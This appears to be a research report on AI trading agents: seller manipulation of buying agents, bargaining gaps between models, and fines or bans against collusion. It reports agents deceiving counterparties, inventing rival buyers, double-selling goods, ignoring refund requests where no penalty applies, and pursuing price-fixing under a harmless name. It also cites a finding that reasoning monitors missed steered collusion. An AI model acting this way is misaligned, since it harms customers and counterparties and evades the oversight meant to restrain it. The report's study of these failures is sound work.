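| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A seller of $130 headphones could charge GPT-4o's customer about $17 more by claiming 10,000 customers. The premium depends on how much an agent cares about price as well as how much it trusts the claim. Claude Sonnet usually chose the expert-recommended headphones when prices were equal, but stopped choosing them once they cost slightly more. Caring about price therefore partly protects an agent against false claims, even if it believes them.

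Buecheler and colleagues treated every claim as true, and an agent that pays more for a popular product isn't necessarily making a mistake. But the agent saw only the claim and couldn't check it, so a false one would have earned the seller the same premium.

Sellers can also gain by rewording descriptions without adding anything false. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agents, and told it not to invent features. In a quarter of cases the product's market share rose significantly, by as much as 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover. The average gain was 2.7 to 5.6 points, depending on which model was buying.

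*Advertising to Agents* (2026), a study of how agents choose among software tools such as weather services, reports that agents gave vague praise as much weight as verifiable claims. Praise next to a numerical limit sometimes led them to pick a tool that couldn't do the job. One small model chose correctly 84% of the time without the praise and 49% with it.

### Newer models and the order of options

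The evidence on whether agents favour particular positions is mixed. Allouah and colleagues found strong position effects for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the models that chose almost evenly across positions in Magentic Marketplace. For Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row of the page to the first could offset roughly a doubling of its price. Position may have mattered less in Magentic Marketplace because the assistants could question sellers before choosing and had only three businesses to choose from.

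Position effects vary between models and can change without warning. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column of the page, while Sonnet 4 favoured the middle. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, a change that could remove the advantage of a seller that had paid for a good position.

Kireyev (2026) tested 28 models in *PriceBench*, including the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 3,600 choices between New York hotels. Five small models chose the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time, almost regardless of what it offered. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5, compared the hotels. Choosing almost entirely by position therefore seems to be mostly a weakness of small models, although some equally small ones avoided it.

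More capable models still had preferences that a seller could benefit from without making false claims. GPT-5.4 was the most price-sensitive model in Kireyev's test and booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, compared with $393 for Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini. But it favoured hotels in the Wyndham chain over similar independent ones, even after Kireyev accounted for their neighbourhoods.

Kireyev's agents saw all their options at once, so his results don't show whether newer models would wait for a second proposal. *PrefBench* (2026) provides related evidence from selling agents. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus each negotiated 7,500 sales with buyers whose budgets they didn't know. They had several rounds to find a better price, and their instructions warned against aiming only for immediate acceptance. All three still settled in the first round at least 98.8% of the time,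 and earned far less than a simple rule that lowered its price gradually. This suggests that newer models can still be too quick to close a deal, although the test differs from Magentic's.

Training can reduce the problem. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an untrained selling agent that received opening bids of $9.00 to $10.50 from three buyers and pursued only the highest bidder. That buyer could pay at most $25.40, while one of the buyers the agent ignored could have paid $40.11. After reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and is rewarded for good results, the agent tested all three buyers before choosing one.

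Instructions help with some weaknesses more than others. Allouah and colleagues found that telling their agents to ignore position made little difference. Adding an instruction to prioritise price reduced the influence of the platform's badge. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of those recommendations almost disappeared. Customers can therefore protect themselves against some marketing by telling their agents what they care about, but they would have to anticipate what sellers might try.

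### Sellers that followed a script

Bansal and colleagues wrote the false credentials and planted instructions themselves, so their results measure how easily a seller can exploit a buying agent, not how often a selling agent would try to. GPT-4o sent all its payments to the manipulative business, which shows that it was a gullible buyer but not whether it would be dishonest as a seller. The other experiments on shopping agents have the same limitation, because researchers chose the claims or told the seller's model not to make anything up.

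In other simulations, the selling agents decide what to say. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), every merchant is a language model that sees some of its product's true features and writes its own listing. A merchant's fabrication level is the share of the features it adds that are false, so a merchant that adds five features, one of them false, has a level of one fifth. Because buyers prefer listings with more attractive features, a merchant can gain sales by inventing some, at least until the platform penalises its reputation.

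*Toolflation* (2026) uses a market for software tools, where sellers compete only through descriptions of up to 300 characters. It reports that selling agents spontaneously adapted their descriptions to influence the buying agents, which distorted the market. In the bargaining experiments of *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents that knew more than the other side were systematically deceptive, including ones based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A buying agent that believes false claims could therefore meet sellers that make them even when no researcher has scripted the claims.

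## Bargaining between stronger and weaker agents

A person can lose money to a better bargainer even when nobody makes a false claim. Anthropic's Project Deal measured this by running the same market four times, with the same 69 employees and belongings. Anthropic could then compare what one person's bicycle sold for when a strong model sold it and when a weaker model did.

Each participant had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what the person's agent had earned and minus what it had spent. The Slack channel looped through the agents at random, and each could post an item, make an offer or close a deal on its turn. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents listed more than 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The average deal was about $22, and each person averaged a little over five deals, counting both purchases and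 sales.

### What the stronger model gained

In the two mixed markets, each participant was randomly assigned either Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. The table gives Anthropic's estimates of the difference Opus made. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

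| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
| Price received as a seller, all four markets | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer, all four markets | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

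The median price across the four markets was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so an extra $2.68 is 22% of the median or 13% of the mean. The difference of two deals may have mattered more, since it is more than a third of what a typical participant completed in the week, although a missed deal is no loss if the goods weren't worth having. The evidence that Opus was better at finding a buyer for a given item is weaker and falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

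The price estimates come from completed deals, and the agents chose whom to deal with. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may overstate Opus's skill at haggling if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. The owner of the goods probably wouldn't care which skill earned the extra money. Anthropic reports that Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably because the averages cover different goods.

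In one of Anthropic's examples, a buyer's agent advertised for any kind of bike, offering up to $100. In an all-Opus market, the seller's agent replied with a ten-year-old folding bike that needed some work, and asked for about $75. The buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. When Haiku sold the same broken bike to the same buyer, it got $38.

Economists describe such a bargain by how the two sides divide the surplus, which is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, calculate the seller's share as

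seller's share = (p − s) / (b − s)

Here p is the price, s is the seller's minimum and b is the buyer's maximum. Suppose Celine would have accepted $30 and Rowan would have paid the $100 he advertised. At $65, Celine gets $35 of the $70 surplus, or 50%. At $38, she gets $8, or 11%. Rowan's limit for a broken bicycle was probably lower than $100, which would raise both of her shares. Either way, she is better off selling at $38 than keeping a bicycle she values at $30.

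The $27 difference is about ten times the average effect of having an Opus seller, so the bicycle sale was not typical. A lab-grown ruby showed a similar gap, selling for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Opus asked for $60, and several buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked for $40, and a buyer negotiated the price down. Even at its full asking price, Haiku would have earned $25 less than Opus.

### What the participants noticed

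In a survey after trading ended, participants saw the results of all four markets and rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so 4 was the fairest score. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each market, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result.

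Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, and warns that the same could happen in real markets. The survey supports this only weakly, because its scale has unfairness at both ends, so opposite complaints cancel out in the average. If the two ends stand for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku user who sold too cheaply and another who paid too much could both be well aware of their losses while the average stayed near 4.

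The rankings came from only 28 people, too few to reveal anything but a strong preference. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant. The 17-to-11 split is consistent with no preference, but also with about 60% of people preferring Opus. Participants' satisfaction with individual deals was 0.217 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but this difference wasn't significant either.

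Participants may also have cared more about what they got than about a few dollars. One agent in the real market bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. All the agents in that market used Opus, so using a strong model evidently didn't prevent useless purchases.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, suggests that this kind of mistake matters a great deal. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded for books their owners would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, and less because of how they traded.

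Still, Project Deal's participants could see what their agents had achieved in four versions of the same market. Celine could compare $38 with $65, while an ordinary user selling a bicycle would see only one price. If people struggle to notice a bad deal when they can compare four results, they will probably find it harder with only one.

### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some participants had asked their agents to negotiate aggressively, for example by starting with very low offers. Others did not want to look like hagglers in front of their coworkers, which may have restrained some agents. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

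The aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not significant. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than other buyers, but this difference was not significant either.

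Tough tactics may still work despite this result. Anthropic assigned the models at random but let people choose their own instructions, so the aggressive sellers may have differed from the others in what they owned and how they valued it. Adjusting for asking prices removes differences in the value of people's goods, but it may also remove part of the effect of aggression, because naming a high price is one of the main ways to bargain aggressively.

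Other experiments indicate that opening prices matter a lot. Bergemann and colleagues had five models play buyer and seller in every combination over the same 600 items, producing 15,000 negotiations. As a seller, the most successful model opened far above its minimum and then conceded gradually. It won the largest share of the surplus and, despite its high opening prices, also closed the most deals. A cautious buyer that conceded quickly did worst on both measures, because raising its offers early showed the seller how much it could afford.

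In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood the information but didn't reliably use it to get a better deal. They often gave up things the other side valued without asking for anything comparable in return, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. This is consistent with the sale of the ruby, where the two models' first prices were already $20 apart.

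The kind of instruction matters too. Anthropic reran every Project Swap market dozens of times and again found that the choice of model affected negotiations more than the instructions did. But Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found a very strong effect from telling each agent how much a delay would cost it. Of the variation in how the two sides divided the surplus, these figures explained 90% of the part that the experimental design could account for. Both agents knew the figures, so a patient agent could credibly hold out, whereas an agent told only to be tough has no comparable leverage.

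### Unequal pairs under controlled conditions

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested unequal pairs of agents. The agents bargained over real products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate, for up to 30 rounds. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. The table shows results for pairs in which one side used DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model at the time, and the other used a weaker model. It covers 39 cases in which every pair reached a deal.

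| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price | Change in amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

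A weak model cost sellers much more than it cost buyers, whereas in Project Deal the two effects were about equal. The retail price probably explains some of this difference. Two strong agents agreed on a discount of only 6.1%, so a weak buyer who got no discount would have paid 6.5% more than a strong one. A weak seller could give away its whole profit margin. Sellers in Project Deal had no retail price to rely on, and a broken bicycle or a secondhand painting doesn't have an obvious one.

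Zhu and colleagues write that the GPT-3.5 seller earned 14% less, but their figure is the drop in the price it received. Its profit must have fallen by a larger percentage because its costs stayed the same. For example, if a seller pays $80 for an item and normally sells it for $100, a 14% drop in price cuts its profit from $20 to $6. The average payment was well over $1 million in every pairing, which suggests that expensive properties largely determine the percentages. GPT-3.5 was already an old model in 2025, so the gap between two current models may be smaller.

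Zhu and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from half a billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and found that larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between size and bargaining success across its models, only a trend among Google's Gemini models.

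Liang and Xu explain how both results could be right. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, in which only the buyer knew how strong demand was. Within a family, the stronger model did better. When the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer, against the same GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share of the surplus fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. But capability predicted results poorly when models from different companies met. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller, compared with 48% for Google's Gemini.

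Liang and Xu cite Project Deal as an example of a better model getting better terms, and argue that this advantage doesn't hold across companies. Project Deal couldn't test this because the models it used, Opus and Haiku, both come from Anthropic. Paying for a stronger model might therefore not help someone whose opponent uses a different company's model.

### Overspending and selling at a loss

A bad bargain can also leave an owner worse off than no deal. Zhu and colleagues included cases in which the buyer's budget was only 80% of the seller's wholesale cost. No price could suit both sides, so the agents should have walked away. Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in almost 18.5% of these cases. Across all budgets, it overspent as a buyer 11.8% of the time and sold at a loss 7.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 overspent in 1.7% of cases and sold at a loss in 0.5%.

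In Liang and Xu's study, more capable models rarely accepted contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest of the three groups of models did so in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest in none. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, every model broke its own price limit less than 1% of the time when a mutually profitable deal was possible. The prompts required agents to calculate their gain before committing to a price, which may have helped.

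Most of these losses look like failures of arithmetic or of following instructions, which can happen even against an honest opponent. Zhu and colleagues also found behavior closer to exploitation. Some sellers asked buyers early on how much they could spend. The buyers often revealed their budgets, despite instructions to avoid it unless necessary, and the sellers then quoted prices near those budgets, even above the retail price. Some buyers accepted without objecting. Rowan's agent took a similar risk when it advertised that he had $100 for a bicycle, but Celine's agent asked for only $75.

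A large budget could also weaken a buyer's bargaining. Buyers with more to spend tended to accept the first price they could afford, and their discounts were up to nearly nine percentage points smaller than those of buyers with the lowest budgets. A user who gives an agent a high spending limit could therefore pay more for the same product.

### Is an unnoticed gap exploitation?

The stronger agents in Project Deal were mostly but not entirely honest. Rowan's agent, playing a cowboy, pleaded poverty while haggling over the bicycle, after announcing that it had $100 to spend. Another agent, arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, falsely said it had been busy moving into a new home. The cowboy was obviously an act, and the story about moving doesn't seem to have gained anybody any money. But Anthropic doesn't report systematically checking what the agents said about the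 goods.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) included such a check in a simulated secondhand market with 100 agents. The program recorded each item's owner and condition, so the researchers could compare listings with the facts. Under ordinary instructions, agents running on all five models tested tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Of the deals these sellers committed to, 15.4% went through even though the item was missing or in worse condition than listed. Some of this may have been carelessness, since the platform didn't reserve an item once a seller had accepted an offer. Still, paying for a missing phone harms a buyer in a different way from overpaying by $2.45 for a real one.

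Agents can also make false statements that don't help them. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that bargained alone with agents that could consult a simulated user. Having a user roughly doubled the rate of misconduct towards the other side, such as misstating an earlier offer or threatening to turn to buyers who didn't exist. This misconduct didn't correlate with how much the agents earned. If the same is true elsewhere, finding a false statement in a negotiation doesn't prove that it caused the price gap.

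Celine was arguably exploited even if everything her agent and Rowan's said about the bicycle was true. She gave up value that a competent trader would have kept, and the $65 sale shows roughly how much. She didn't choose the weaker agent, and in a real market she might never find out that she had one. A company that knew its agent could outbargain most customers' agents would be profiting from those customers' ignorance, much as a seller might profit from somebody's urgent need.

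Sellers can also face different degrees of pressure. The buyer had the same instructions when Haiku sold the bicycle for $38, so it presumably told Haiku some version of the cowboy's hard-luck story. If Haiku lowered its price in response, the deal resembles the discounts that Anthropic's office shop gave to customers who complained about fairness. If Haiku opened with a low price, the price was not a response to pressure.

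The case against is better. The size of a loss doesn't show how it came about, and asking for a lower price involves no deceit, broken promise, collusion or abuse of need. If every uneven bargain counted, the term would cover both Opus 5.5, which invented its previous supplier's prices, and an agent that opened with a firm offer and waited. Celine's deal may also have left her better off than no deal, as in the example where her minimum was $30. She also got Haiku by chance, so the buyer didn't arrange the mismatch.

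When a stronger agent gets a better price honestly, as in Project Deal, the weaker side is therefore at a disadvantage but isn't being exploited by that agent. The supplier of the agents may still have treated people unfairly, for example by giving its poorer customers a weaker model without telling them. The judgement would change if a selling agent learned to recognise weak buying agents and raised its prices only for them. Even if it never said anything false, it would be deliberately targeting people who couldn't defend themselves. Asking for a buyer's budget and then charging more than the retail price comes close to this.

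Rules against lying wouldn't help someone in Celine's position, but taking part in the negotiation might. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents that could consult a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents that only had the user's preferences in their prompts. About half of that gain remained when the user spoke freely only at the start. Haiku 4.5 gained 19.0%, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant improvement, so consultation may help weaker models more. But both sides in each negotiation used the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a user's help could let Haiku match Opus.

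## Rules, supervisors and penalties

Researchers have tried to restrain trading agents with measures ranging from a checklist to fines that take all of a seller's profit. The checklist seems to have been one of the more useful measures. In Project Vend's first phase, the agent often answered a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. In the second phase, Anthropic told it to check both the price and the delivery time with its research tools before quoting. This tended to raise prices and lengthen delivery times, but the quotes became more realistic.

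Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes and says it rediscovered the value of bureaucracy, because procedures give a business a kind of institutional memory, which is especially useful to an agent with a limited context window. An agent that has to check the cost of every new product doesn't need to remember losing money on tungsten cubes. But a procedure covers only the mistakes its author expected. Checking costs and delivery times did not stop the agent from believing a colleague's false report of a vote.

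### A supervisor built on the same model

Anthropic also put the shopkeeper under a chief-executive agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop the shopkeeper from handing out discounts and free items. Seymour Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and the shopkeeper had to report to it in a Slack channel. Its rules included "All financial decisions require CEO approval."

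After Seymour Cash was introduced, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

A refund can cost the shop much more than a discount. If a customer would have paid full price for a $10 item, a 25% discount costs the shop $2.50, while a full refund costs it $10. If the shop used to give 100 such discounts and ten such refunds, cutting the discounts by 80% would save $200, but tripling the refunds would cost $200 and cancel the saving. Anthropic doesn't give the original numbers, so nobody outside the company can tell which effect was larger. It says the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive.

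Anthropic attributes the supervisor's weaknesses partly to both agents using the same underlying model. Two copies of a model have had the same training, so they will often wrongly accept the same requests. Suppose the shopkeeper wrongly accepts one bad request in five. If the supervisor also accepts one in five, but its errors are independent of the shopkeeper's, only one in 25 gets past both. If both agents accept the same bad requests, one in five still gets through and the supervisor only adds delay.

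The two copies had different instructions, so they didn't behave identically. Seymour Cash refused some requests, and in the newsroom it initially asked for confirmation of the forged board minutes. But like the shopkeeper, it tended to give in after more discussion. The two agents sometimes talked all night, and their business messages turned into declarations of "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually reduced this with more forceful prompts.

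Seymour Cash was also unreliable with numbers. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. An ordinary program would have calculated the gap correctly. It could also have blocked every sale below the shop's 50% margin, and nobody could have talked it into an exception.

The before-and-after figures don't isolate the supervisor's effect, because much else about the shop and its customers changed in the second phase. Anthropic doesn't say whether the figures account for changes in sales, so some of the extra refunds may be due to higher sales. Some customers may also have received a refund or a credit instead of the discount they would have had before. A high approval rate isn't necessarily a failure, since the shopkeeper may have stopped forwarding requests that it predicted the supervisor would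 refuse.

### Not knowing the law and evading it

Neither agent noticed a legal problem when an Anthropic engineer asked to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions himself, and he and the shop would then settle the difference between the market price and $0.65. The shop would owe him $60 if onions rose to $0.80, and he would owe the shop the same amount if they fell to $0.50.

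Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans contracts of this kind. Seymour Cash apologised and cancelled the plan. Even if it had been legal, the deal would have been odd, because the shop would have taken on the risk of a rise in onion prices without selling any onions, and the draft terms included no fee for taking that risk.

Opus 5's conduct in the Arena is harder to excuse as ignorance. According to TechRepublic, it recognised at one point that price-fixing could breach the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrict competition, but later proposed similar coordination anyway, including minimum prices and a division of products between sellers. The Act can also apply when software helps set prices. The law firm DLA Piper reports that in July 2026 a US appeals court revived a Sherman Act lawsuit that accuses Atlantic City casino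 hotels of fixing room prices through shared software.

An agent that doesn't know a rule may comply once somebody names it, as Seymour Cash did. Naming the rule again is unlikely to help much with an agent that knows it and is looking for a way around it. The two kinds of agent can be hard to tell apart in a long game. Opus 5 may have lost its earlier reasoning about the Sherman Act from its context window, or it may have wrongly believed that dividing up products was different from fixing prices.

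The evidence of evasion is stronger for Fable 5. Andon Labs titled its post on that model "Misbehaving, with Plausible Deniability". The model ruled out price-fixing as illegal, but later settled on "market stabilization" as a harmless name for it. It would have had no reason to look for a harmless name if it had forgotten the rule.

### A management that never acted

Agents in the Arena could email the experiment's nominal management to complain about one another. TechRepublic, citing TechCrunch, reports that every message got the same automatic reply: "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon." Management never intervened, so GPT-5.6 Sol's request that it fine or disqualify Opus 5 had no effect.

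In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty for doing so. It paid $8.54 in refunds across all six games of the July 2026 round, while Sol paid $655 in the same games, with the same lack of penalties. The two may have received different numbers of valid complaints, but that is unlikely to explain a 77-fold difference. Weak enforcement allowed Opus 5 to keep its customers' money, but it did not lead Sol to do the same.

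Andon Labs hasn't described a round in which management punished misconduct, so the Arena can't show how much enforcement would have changed. Some of the agents' reasoning suggests it would have had an effect. Opus 4.8 turned down one cartel partly because it was risky and probably against the rules. If cartels regularly led to fines, a model that refuses for this reason might refuse them more often, or it might try harder to hide them.

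### A written ban compared with fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with actual penalties. It used the kind of market studied in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where agents divided up products without communicating. Two firms each decide how much of two products to make, and each product's price falls as its total quantity rises. Economists call this Cournot competition. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than its rival can.

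With the demand and costs from the 2024 study, a product's price is $100 minus half the total quantity on sale. A firm pays $40 a unit to make its cheaper product and $50 to make the other. If the firms compete in both products, each product sells for $63.33 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If they divide the market, so that each makes only its cheaper product and charges the monopoly price of $70, each firm earns $1,800, about a quarter more.

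Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each of three conditions, which made 90 runs per condition:

- No rule, with agents told only to maximise long-run profit.
- A written ban on collusion, market division and restricting output, which also said that the agents' decisions "may be monitored".
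- Monitoring by an ordinary program, which issued warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and could rise to 75% and then 100%.

In the condition with fines, each agent also received a notice every round giving its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to regain good standing. The researchers rated collusion in each run from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with normal competition.

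| Outcome | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Combined profit of the two firms | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The ban reduced the number of severe cases from 45 to 40 out of 90, which could easily be chance. Monitoring and fines reduced it to five. They also lowered the average rating by 1.28 points compared with no rule, which is more than the typical variation between runs, and the rating fell in all six pairings. The ban's effect was much less consistent. Under it, Grok-4 Fast's average rating dropped from 3.20 to 2.40, while GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

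Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect of fines with a standard condition for deterrence:

p × S ≥ extra profit from collusion

p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, and S is the expected size of that penalty. In the example above, collusion earns an extra $356 a round. A fine of 35% of $1,800 is $630, so it deters a firm that cares only about profit if the chance of paying it is more than 56%. If the fine is the full $1,800, a 20% chance is enough. The written ban mentioned possible monitoring but led to no penalty, so S was zero.

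The threat of penalties wasn't enough by itself to stop firms from breaking the rules. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took some action, if only a warning, in 81 of the 90 runs. One GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028.20 in fines by round 25 and had made no progress towards the two clean rounds it needed for relief. The penalties seem to have worked mostly by correcting firms after they broke the rules.

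The experiment also probably overstates the benefit to customers. The program penalised specialisation and dominance, the same two features the researchers used to rate collusion, and the notices advised firms to diversify. A firm could follow this advice, make equal amounts of both products and still keep output low enough to hold prices up. The program would sometimes catch this, since it also looked for firms that moved together or stopped changing their output, but the collusion rating would not. Profits fell, but part of the drop was the fines. The prices customers paid would be a better measure.

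### Bans, warnings and fines in pricing games

Three other studies from 2026 do report prices. All three put language models in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used for simpler algorithms. The competitive price in that market is about $1.47, and the monopoly price is about $1.92. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran each condition seven times. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports averages of 20 runs with a small DeepSeek model, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) includes a test of GPT-5-mini with five runs per condition.

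| Study | Model | Restraint | Price without it | Price with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garra | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Warning that the market is monitored | $1.73 | $1.58 |
| Garra | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Damages deducted from profit | $1.73 | $1.51 |
| *Collusion Risks* | DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | Notice that behaviour will be monitored | $1.67 | $1.62 |
| *Collusion Risks* | DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | Instruction to avoid collusion | $1.67 | $1.90 |
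| *Collusion Risks* | DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | Fines set by another copy of the model | $1.67 | $1.64 |
| *On the Fragility* | GPT-5-mini | Instruction to avoid collusion | $2.31 | $1.04 |

Garra's damages grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the formula, and a search of their written plans found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. They still moved close to the competitive price, so a penalty can apparently work without a written rule. These figures come from the more collusive of two prompts. Under the other prompt, which reminded agents that lower prices sell more, average prices were already slightly below the competitive level.

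When told not to collude, sellers run by the small DeepSeek model earned less, but their customers paid more. When the prompt also included Wikipedia's definition of a cartel, the average price rose to $2.07, above the monopoly price. The model seems to have become worse at setting prices. GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better, according to the same study.

GPT-5-mini, by contrast, cut its prices to almost nothing above cost when told not to collude. Two agents told to value future profits charged 57% more than the competitive price without a ban, but 29% less than that price when given a simple instruction to avoid collusion. This left them only about four cents above their cost of $1, and each seller earned roughly a tenth of what it would under normal competition. Customers benefit in the short run, but few businesses would keep using such an agent.

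GPT-5 Mini was also the model whose collusion rating rose under the written ban in the Cournot market. The difference may come from what each game required. An agent can avoid collusion in a pricing game by charging less. In the Cournot market, it had to make more of a product that its rival could produce more cheaply, which is a much less obvious way to compete. The prompts also differed. Bans can work, but their effect depends heavily on the model and the market. TechRepublic mentions another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour across the models tested.

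Even when a ban would work, companies may have no incentive to add it to their agents' instructions, and a regulator may be unable to verify that they have done so, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes.

Fines set by another copy of the same model had little effect. The sellers' excess profit fell from 44% to 39% of what full collusion would have earned them, a difference well within the margin of error. This may be because the copy shared the sellers' blind spots, but the fines were also small, generally a few percent of profit. Garra's damages averaged about 5% of profit near the end of the runs, but they followed a formula that consistently made overcharging less profitable.

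Reading an agent's reasoning may not reliably catch collusion either. In *Collusion Risks*, researchers altered the DeepSeek model's internal activity as it reasoned, which moved its pricing from nearly competitive to strongly collusive. Other language models that read its written reasoning could not detect the difference. The intervention may have broken a normal connection between reasoning and action, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that such monitoring fails. In the Arena, written reasoning often revealed an agent's plans.

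Adding competitors can lower prices more effectively than adding rules. When Garra introduced a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level, the two language-model sellers cut their prices to an average of $1.33. But in *On the Fragility*, prices rose from 22% to 36% above the competitive level when a third language-model seller joined, and came close to the competitive level only with five sellers. A seller that sets prices at random can't learn to cooperate, which may be why adding one brought prices down.

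### What a clean test would vary

Neither Project Vend nor the Arena has varied one restraint at a time. The Cournot experiment came closer, but its condition with fines combined monitoring, penalties, status notices and advice, and no condition had monitoring without penalties. A cleaner test would compare four conditions: no written rule or penalty, the rule alone, the penalty alone, and both. Further runs could then vary the chance of detection and the size of the fine.

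Researchers would have to keep the model fixed, because models can behave very differently under the same rules. In Andon Labs' separate business simulation, for example, Fable 5 formed cartels more than twice as often as Opus 4.8. If a shop switched models when it introduced a rule, the rule could appear to work even if it had no effect.

The test would also need far more runs than an Arena round. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the gap between those two models, from 75% of games to 33%, researchers would need about 20 games per condition, or 80 in total. With three GPT-6 Astra agents in each game, that would cost nearly $200,000 if each agent's fees were $810, the same as when it runs alone. Using cheaper models would cost less, but the results might not apply to the strongest models.

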